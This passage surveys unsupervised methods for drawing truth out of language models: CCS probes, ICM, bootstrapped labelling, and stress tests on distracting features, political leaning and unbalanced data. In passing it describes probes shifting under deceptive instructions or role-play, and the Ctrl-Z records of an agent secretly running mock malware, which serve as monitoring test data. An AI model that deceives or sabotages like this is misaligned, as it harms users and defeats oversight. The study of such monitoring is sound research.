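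In the first experiment, the texts asked whether a film review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while PCA and k-means predicted the added word with high accuracy. Many CCS seeds predicted it with 100% accuracy and others did not, although the seeds differed only in their starting weights. PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still did well when the task was to identify a text's topic. The random words affected the instruction-trained model less, though some of its CCS probes learned them too.

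Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues, explains that a probe can still pick up the word because the word can change how far apart the two halves are. Suppose that, along some direction, switching "negative" to "positive" moves the activations by 5 units in prompts with "Banana" and by 3 in prompts with "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 4, leaving +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. A probe can then confidently give the two groups opposite answers based only on the word.

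The second experiment replaced the random words with a character's opinion, since real datasets don't end in words like "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and said that she found the review positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's tone badly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the instruction-trained model needed about five.

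This result is good evidence that an opinion can interfere with a probe, but weaker evidence that the probe found a representation of what Alice believes. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's verdict matched the last word of the text. The prompt is also worded almost as an invitation to copy her.

In the third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic. Without stating her opinion, the prompt gave worked examples in which she avoided the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly identified companies correctly.

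That result comes closest to showing a probe learning a character's view, but it is also the least reliable. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three smaller models, and suspect that those models represent Alice's attitude less clearly. The wording is also a problem, because the texts ended by stating which choice "Alice says". If Alice avoids "company", it is true that she says the other choice, so a probe that followed her view may have been tracking the truth of that sentence.

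The last experiment planted nothing. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt began with instructions to take questions literally and beware of myths. Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous and its results too variable, so they repeated the test with another set of true and false claims. On Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, they got these accuracies:

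| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Same, given to "Professor Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The bottom row suggests that the information was equally available under all three prompts and the wording only affected how easily a method without labels could find it. Someone without any labels would not know which prompt to use.

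### How much the consistency loss contributes

PCA has no consistency loss, yet it picked up many of the same distracting features as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that, in every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions.

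As Schouten and Bloem's account of the variance implies, any large difference within pairs tends to have a low CCS loss, whether it comes from the answer, Alice's opinion or a random word. The loss therefore does little to pick out truth. Writing the questions as contrast pairs seems to contribute most, because it makes the answer one of the few things that differ within a pair.

### Would more logic help?

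These results are an experimental version of Russell's objection to the coherence theory. The "Banana" labels are coherent but have nothing to do with the films. Coherentists reply that only sets of propositions that people actually believe count. That would rule out the "Banana" labels, since nobody judges films that way, but not Alice's labels if the model represents her as believing them.

An obvious improvement is to require the labels to respect more logic than negation. For example, "Bats are blind", "Lisbon is in Portugal" and the two joined by "and" have $2^3 = 8$ possible labellings if each statement only has to have the opposite label to its negation. Also requiring the "and" sentence to be labelled true exactly when both its parts are labelled true removes four of these, including the correct labelling with true and false swapped.

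Four labellings remain, though, one for each combination of answers to the two simple questions. With negation alone, $n$ unrelated questions have $2^n$ logically perfect labellings, and adding any number of sentences with "and", "or" and "not" doesn't change that.

Adding more logical constraints does rule out some rivals to truth, including majority opinion. Suppose 60% of people believe bats are blind, 60% believe goldfish forget everything within seconds, and 30% believe both. A probe that tracked majority opinion would label each claim true but the two joined by "and" false, which breaks the rule for "and". A probe that tracked the opinions of a single character who believes both claims and accepts what follows from them would break no rule. Adding constraints from meaning or scientific theory wouldn't exclude a character whose beliefs also respect those constraints.

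For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect later consistency methods to have the same problem. They also reject Burns's hope that the list of truth-like features is short. Representing the beliefs of political groups, religions, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and a model can represent a great many features. This is a prediction, and their experiments tested only a few planted features. Real people are rarely consistent about everything, so a long series of logical tests might eliminate most of the features that represent their beliefs. But a model's own knowledge is unlikely to be perfectly consistent either, so a strict enough test might also reject the feature that represents it.

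Two philosophers, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, had already argued in 2023 that coherence can't isolate truth. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B using sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Their linear probes reached nearly perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. Some of their more complex probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, despite the normalisation meant to hide it.

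Training probes on labels didn't solve the problem either. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements, almost all without "not", and tested them on negated ones, five of the six results were worse than chance. When they added negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts. They used LLaMA, a pretrained model, so their results fit the later finding in *Represented but misread* that pretrained models can mishandle "not" in ways that further training corrects.

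### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation. In the example with differences of 5 and 3, it would subtract 5 from the "Banana" pairs and 3 from the "Shed" pairs, which would completely remove the added word's effect. The method isn't given these groups, so it finds them by averaging the activations of the two halves of each pair and clustering the averages. It then normalises each cluster separately. Every pair has one true half and one false half, so truth should cancel out in the average and the clusters shouldn't group the pairs by their correct answers.

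On film reviews with Mistral-7B, the accuracies were:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words, but with Alice's opinion it helped only CCS. It changed the results for different prompt wordings by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues say that the method can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

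But a later paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added a professor's answer to mathematics problems and found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that Alice had only two opinions, which form two clusters, while the professor gave a different number for each problem.

### Do truth directions survive a change of context?

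Probes trained with labels help show how much of the trouble comes from the lack of labels. Several studies find that the directions these probes learn also work on new logical forms. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes trained on plain and negated statements also worked on statements with "and" and "or", although the best layer differed between models. In the same paper, instructions to deceive sharply shifted Llama-3.1-8B's internal features around layers 10 to 15.

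*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tried a harder case, statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". It scored probes by how often they ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about which statements were true, but mostly along a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost at right angles to the original.

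Evidence from conversations is the most worrying for anyone who wants to find a model's own view. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labelled data to train probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that set up an "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers, so that the probes would learn which answers are factual rather than which answers the situation calls for. They then had the model read a conversation in which the assistant promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

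Afterwards, the probe still separated true from false answers about basic science, but it rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the probe's ratings flipped as the model switched sides. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, in which the representation follows the character the model is playing, rather than as a change in belief.

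The model may still have a separate representation of what it knows, which these probes missed because it agrees with the character's view in ordinary contexts. Mallen and Belrose's probes kept working where models had learned to give untruthful answers, which gives some hope of finding such a representation. But the usual assistant may also be just another character, in which case the model has no separate view of its own to find. We can't tell from the conversations which is right.

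CCS was less robust than the probes trained with labels. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times on the same model and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on basic facts with no conversation beforehand. After a long conversation, many of these probes scored below chance even on basic facts.

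## Internal coherence maximisation: choosing labels that predict one another

CCS checks an answer only against its opposite, so it can't detect that an answer about bats fits badly with an answer about goldfish. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. ICM checks every label against all the others.

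ICM uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. When a prompt lists several claims, each labelled "True" or "False", and ends with an unlabelled claim, a pretrained model assigns a probability to each of the two words as the next label. This is *few-shot prompting*, and the labelled claims are the examples, or shots. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others.

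### Scoring a set of labels

The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gives the main part of the score, *mutual predictability*, as

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the set without that claim. The model predicts each claim's label from all the other labelled claims, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the labels in $D$. These logarithms are never positive, so the best possible score is zero.

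There is a cheap way to score well, which is to label everything "True". After a hundred examples that all end in "True", a model will confidently predict another. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, met this problem with a similar score, and dealt with it by adding a reward for using a variety of answers. ICM uses logic instead. Its second term counts contradictions:

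$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The function $c$ is 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same sum as true, or if one ranks reply A above reply B and the other ranks B above A. $U$ is the overall score, and the weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

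This example uses four claims: "Bats are blind", "Bats can see", "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" and "Goldfish can remember things for months". The two claims about each animal must get opposite labels. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the model gives all four labels within each row the same probability.

| Labelling | Labels in order | Probability of each label given the other three | $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
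|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoology | F, T, F, T | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Popular belief | T, F, T, F | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Mixed | F, T, T, F | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | T, T, T, T | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

"All true" has the highest mutual predictability and the highest overall score. It contains two contradictions, which the double sum counts once from each side, but the resulting penalty of 4 is small compared with a term multiplied by 50. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising $U$ left many contradictions in the labels. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly, which removes the last row and leaves zoology with the highest score.

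The first two rows are the same labelling with "true" and "false" swapped. CCS would give them equal scores. ICM can score them differently because its labels are English words, and the model has learned from its training texts how people use "True" and "False". But the formula doesn't directly reward correct labels. If the model had given 0.7 to the labels in the first row and 0.8 to those in the second, ICM would have chosen the second row, according to which bats are blind.

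### Searching for the labels

A set of 2,560 claims has $2^{2560}$ possible labellings, far too many to score, so ICM builds up a good one step by step. It begins with about eight claims, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions. Starting with random labels on every claim often trapped the search in a bad labelling, while starting with none left the model with too little idea of the task. Each round then has four steps:

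1. ICM picks a claim, which may already have a label. It strongly favours unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
2. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current set.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score.
4. It compares the new overall score with the old one and decides whether to keep the change.

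The algorithm repairs contradictions before scoring because a new label may be correct and an older one wrong. Suppose the set already contains "Bats are blind: True" and the new label is "Bats can see: True". Without the repair, the contradiction would count against the correct label, and the older mistake could survive only because it was added first.

ICM always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. This is a version of simulated annealing, a standard technique for escaping labellings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. With the paper's settings, ICM would accept a 5-point drop in the score 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 rounds.

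The search doesn't depend much on whether its first labels are correct. When Wen and colleagues started it on TruthfulQA with eight wrong labels, accuracy dropped only moderately. Removing the logical rules also made little difference on TruthfulQA. But on Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, the search without those rules nearly always gave every example the same label.

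### Results against human labels

To test the labels, Wen and colleagues used them as prompt examples or training data for Meta's Llama 3 models, then measured the models' accuracy on new items. The team compared these labels with *golden* labels (the benchmark's own correct answers) and with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For Alpaca, they compared them with the dataset's ordinary human labels, which came from one person per item. "GSM8K verification" means judging whether a worked solution to a school mathematics problem is correct.

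| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Golden or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (golden) |

Without any examples, the pretrained models were correct about 60% of the time on TruthfulQA and close to 50% on GSM8K and Alpaca, so the gains are large.

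The author-gender task tests whether ICM can draw out an ability that people lack. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man wrote. The researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Five hired annotators, all experienced readers and writers, got 60% of the test items right, while ICM got 80%, so people could not have supplied good labels for this task.

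Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, warned that models learn popular misconceptions by imitating human text. ICM's score of 91% on their questions suggests that its labels mostly agree with experts rather than with these misconceptions. But the score probably overstates ICM's ability. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), found that ICM's consistency check for this dataset uses the correct labels. The check requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels match. If a question has four false answers and the model recognises one of them as absurd, the check forces it to label the other three false as well. CCS scored 63% on TruthfulQA without this help.

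Writing style may also have helped ICM. On a newer two-answer version of TruthfulQA, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It scored 68.9% without seeing the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version, also without the questions. Neither test is quite the same as the one used for ICM, and Namjoo and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer to a question about a myth. But ICM rewards any pattern that makes labels predictable, including a cautious tone. In the comments under the LessWrong post on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone replicating the work said they had asked the system to explain its TruthfulQA labels.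 It described one group as factually correct, "nuanced or context-dependent" statements and the other as myths and "exaggerated oversimplifications". This explanation mixes truth with tone, though a model's explanation of its own labels is weak evidence.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and the assistant then learned by trial and error to get high scores from it. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

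Showing a model thousands of long examples in one prompt is impractical, so this experiment used a modified ICM. It divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match.

The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to better human labels for those subjects. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure how well the responses matched that model's preferences, not whether they were true.

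ICM looks less effective when the reward models are compared directly. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels did slightly better than 5,000 human labels, but with Claude 4 Sonnet they did worse on average. On two of the hardest test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. The stronger model apparently learned something from the human labels that it could not work out from its own judgements.

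### The poems about the sun

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test designed to make ICM fail. The test used the preferences of an imaginary person who likes poems about the sun. In each generated pair of poems, only one mentioned the word "sun", and that poem always counted as the better one. The prompt asked which poem was better without mentioning this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

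Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, and probably easy to predict once a prompt contained enough of them. But the search was not steered towards them, because at each step it relies on the model's prediction of which poem someone would call better, and nothing in the model's texts connects the sun with this person's taste. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only find concepts that are already *salient* to the model. ICM fails the changed-fact question for the same reason, since the model's texts contain nothing about the disease that blinds every bat overnight.

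This weakness may also protect ICM. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could learn whether a prompt ended in "Banana". Labels based on "Banana" might also score well on mutual predictability, since a model can learn such a rule from examples. But ICM's search is unlikely to find them if it starts from how the model already uses "True", so any protection would come from that starting point rather than from the score.

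### What the labels have to fit

In ICM, unlike in CCS, how well a label fits depends on everything the pretrained model has absorbed from human text. This is much closer to what coherence theorists mean by coherence. It also gives ICM something like their reply to Russell, since the claim that Jane Austen was hanged fits badly with what people have written about her. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) treat ICM and several related methods as one kind of optimisation. They make a similar argument, that most coherent falsehoods score badly because they contradict the training text.

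ICM can use connections between subjects that nobody has written down as rules, but it also inherits popular errors. A myth that people repeat often, and mostly without correction, fits the training text well. TruthfulQA may understate this problem, because its myths are famous enough for many writers to have debunked them.

ICM can find opinions as readily as facts. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran it on survey questions once for each of 13 countries and three American political affiliations, with a prompt naming the group. They then used the labels as examples for predicting the group's answers to other questions. Accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for political affiliations, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples used the groups' real answers. The same score recovers the views of both Democrats and Republicans,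 who can't both be right where they contradict each other. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements in the same way in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The prompt's wording is therefore what directs ICM towards truth, and ICM finds what the model associates with that wording.

Mahbub and colleagues found that more coherent labels were less accurate for Nigeria, a country they suspect the training text covers poorly. They used ICM to identify the four survey questions with the least certain labels, fixed those labels to the real answers, and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions rose by 33 percentage points to 70%, while the coherence score fell.

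Coherence also affects how well a model learns from the labels. Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping the same share correct. When used as examples, the changed labels gave accuracy about eight points lower on both surveys. Wen and colleagues found the same effect on their own tasks. This helps when the labels follow the right pattern, but a model should also learn a consistent mistake more easily than a scattered one.

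### Simpler methods that do about as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods to see which parts of ICM mattered. For each method, they measured how much it closed the accuracy gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many examples with golden labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 75% would close three-quarters of the gap.

Examples with *random* labels closed between 53% and 93% of it, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of question it is answering. That part of ICM's success has nothing to do with coherence. (The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the models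 look worse without examples than they were.)

The most useful additions were logical consistency and *bootstrapping*, which means reusing the model's answers as examples. In bootstrapped few-shot labelling, the model first labels some items with no examples. The researcher puts eight of those items and their labels, half "True" and half "False", into a prompt for labelling a new batch, then uses labels from that batch in a longer prompt. Gadetsky and colleagues had used an early form of this method, which raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on GSM8K by 39 points. Shrivastava and colleagues' version, which enforced logical consistency between rounds, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

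Bootstrapping also takes much less computation than ICM. ICM recalculates the predictability of the whole labelled set whenever it considers a change, so the computation grows with the square of the number of items. ICM took hours to label 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code with the original settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct answers could not have known when to stop.

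Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. A researcher who mentored the follow-up work commented under the LessWrong post that the work had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The new results show that researchers don't need to maximise mutual predictability explicitly, but it may still matter, because bootstrapping chooses each label in light of earlier ones and so tends to increase it.

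The match with golden labels also depended on Wen and colleagues' small training sets, which had about 2,000 items per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, of up to about 30,000 items, golden labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested, which did not include ICM, gained less, and most gained nothing or fell to 50–55% accuracy. They argue that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas labels it produced itself can only draw out what it already knew. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* argues that the usual test datasets could also make unsupervised methods look better than they are.

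## Stress tests of coherence methods: political leaning, unbalanced data and questions without answers

Most tests of CCS and ICM use datasets that suit these methods. Truth is usually the most prominent difference between the statements, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without these advantages for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. None of the methods they tried worked reliably on them.

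### The methods compared

The experiments simulate the situation of a researcher who has a pretrained model, hard questions without labels, and much easier questions with labels. The models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, had to judge each item without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it labels the hard questions | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Takes the model's direct answer | None |
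| Random few-shot | Shows the model examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Shows the model examples that it labelled in earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS and PCA | Find a direction from the differences within contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns a direction from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy questions |
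| CCS with easy labels | Minimises the CCS loss on hard questions plus the errors on easy ones | Easy questions |
| Ensembles | Combine the scores of 128 or 256 random or PCA directions | None or easy questions |

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped few-shot labelling instead of ICM, because it is about as accurate and needs much less compute. For comparison, they also used the correct labels for the hard questions in some prompts and to train some probes.

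The researchers gave the unsupervised probes some help that a real user wouldn't have. They used labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true", and they took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics problems. Any failures therefore occurred under fairly favorable conditions.

### When another pattern is more prominent than truth

Farquhar and colleagues had already misled probes with Alice's opinion of film reviews. Canavan and colleagues ran a similar test on more methods, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. In one version, they added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks, question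 marks and full stops to one solution changed most accuracies by less than five points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed them by less than two.

The researchers explain this by proposing that a professor's endorsement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible but a little circular, since the main evidence that the endorsement is more salient is that it does more damage. An endorsement is also evidence, unlike an exclamation mark. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so it would be reasonable for a model that had learned this from its training texts to follow a professor's endorsement.

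That explanation doesn't apply to LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political stance better than factual correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA directions still produced labels that matched political stance better.

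This may be partly because many fact-checked claims concern details of policy or of a politician's record, which a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned. But a method that can't find the truth should give uncertain or haphazard labels, and these methods instead gave labels that answered a different question.

A third dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from news websites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapped few-shot labelling, the labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Naming the concept in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the methods find it. This is also a problem for ICM, which relies on the prompt's wording.

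ICM failed on the poems about the sun because the model couldn't have learned the imaginary person's taste. Factual correctness, by contrast, is a concept that appears often in any language model's training data, and the prompt named it, but another pattern was stronger.

Political leaning is also a better rival to truth than "Banana" or "Shed", because people who share a political outlook actually hold many beliefs that support one another. The coherentist's reply to Russell therefore does not exclude a labelling by political side.

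### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on balanced data. Balancing data requires knowing the labels, and in some uses the data will be very unbalanced. For example, most code that a company screens for sabotage will be harmless.

In theory, unbalanced data should make CCS and PCA fail, because of how they normalise the activations. Suppose that, along some direction, ending a text in "Yes" instead of "No" adds 4 to the activations, and being true instead of false adds 2. For a correct solution, the "Yes" text is true, so the difference within the pair is $4 + 2 = 6$. For a wrong solution, it is $4 - 2 = 2$. If half the solutions are correct, the average difference is 4, and subtracting it leaves +2 for correct solutions and −2 for wrong ones. But if every solution in the training data is wrong, the average difference is 2, and subtracting it leaves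 0 for every pair, which removes the effect of truth as well as the effect of the last word.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. They measured how often a method ranked a correct solution above a wrong one, where chance is again 0.5. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than with balanced data, but they did as well as with balanced data or better when all the solutions were wrong.

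The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. It may happen because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. The differences within pairs would then be 1 for some and 3 for others instead of always 2, and normalisation would leave −1 and +1, which still lie along the right direction. But the same argument should work for correct solutions, so it can't be the whole explanation.

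The result is also less useful than it looks, because ranking solutions doesn't require a cut-off between true and false. In the example, a probe normalised on wrong solutions alone would score new wrong solutions around 0 and correct ones around 4. Someone using the usual cut-off of 0 would accept about half of the wrong solutions.

The second test of unbalanced data, Ctrl-Z, used records of an AI agent typing ten commands into a computer. In the malicious records, the agent downloads a harmless imitation of malware and runs it on the tenth command. Methods had to rank safe records above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training data. That probe scored 0.87 on the larger model, although its only labels concerned which of two numbers was larger.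 On the smaller model it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

Results on Ctrl-Z were already poor with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to other salient features, such as answer length, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. Even the better scores may be partly due to a flaw in the data. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe records and none in the malicious records, so a method could partly succeed by recognising that model's style.

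Rebalancing the training data with rough labels from zero-shot answers may not solve the problem because, as the researchers point out, those labels may themselves follow the wrong feature. On LIAR, this could produce equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements.

### Arithmetic mixed with politics

Some questions can't be answered with the information a model has, and some may have no correct answer at all. A good method should indicate uncertainty on these questions and confidence on the rest. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for wrong ones, and intermediate scores for the political claims.

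Their measure, *relative confidence*, is the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. If $G$ is the set of scores on GSM8K and $P$ the set on politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

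These invented scores show how it works:

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half +1, half −1 | All +4 | 11% |

The first row shows the ideal result. In the second, the method's confidence is exactly as high for politics as for arithmetic. In the third, the method has mainly learned to distinguish the two subjects.

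With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, scoring above 0.8. But every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, in some cases for the reason given in the third row. CCS, for instance, separated mathematics from politics, though the researchers admit that the artificial mixture is partly to blame. Bootstrapped few-shot labelling failed in a more worrying way. It ranked the solutions well but treated political claims as ordinary facts, and Canavan and colleagues report that it marked *all* the politically liberal answers correct.

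A philosopher who thinks that normative claims can be true might object that the test assumes the ideal score for every such claim is in the middle. But even on that view, a method shouldn't assign as much confidence to a disputed political claim as to a sum, and marking one side right every time is an implausible way to discover moral truth. We would expect this pattern from a search for labels that fit together, because once a prompt contains several liberal claims marked "True", the same label fits the next liberal claim.

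### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to fix the methods. The first was to combine many directions, hoping that at least some track truth. One version adds the directions one at a time and reverses each one that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, so that they don't cancel out. This uses no labels, but if most of the directions follow political leaning, the ensemble probably will too.

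The other idea was to use labels for easy questions to rule out irrelevant features. An ensemble can give more weight to directions that rank easy statements correctly, or a probe can minimise both the CCS loss on hard questions and ordinary errors on easy ones. This is close to Burns's plan for choosing among truth-like features.

Both ideas helped sometimes. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and no combination solved the problem of confident political answers. Easy labels also can't separate truth from common opinion, because common opinion is correct on easy questions such as which of two numbers is larger.

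The comparison leaves out consistency checks stricter than those in CCS and bootstrapping, and methods that retrain the model on its labels, so it doesn't show that every coherence method would fail.

### A probe with a third answer

CCS and ICM have no label for "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need one because a model often has too little information to support either a statement or its negation. They count a statement $\phi$ as true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches some threshold, false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short, where $K$ is what the model has learned.

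They reject three assumptions behind earlier probes. One is that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single line, so that

$$P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K)$$

CCS's consistency loss enforces this same equation. The equation leaves some room for ignorance, since giving 0.5 to both a statement and its negation satisfies it. But 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the subject never appeared in the model's training data, and CCS's confidence loss penalises 0.5 in both cases.

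They also reject the assumption that people's labels show what the model has learned. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model that had never been trained on text about Bissau would not have learned whether the statement is true. The remaining assumption is that the last token of a statement carries the information about its truth.

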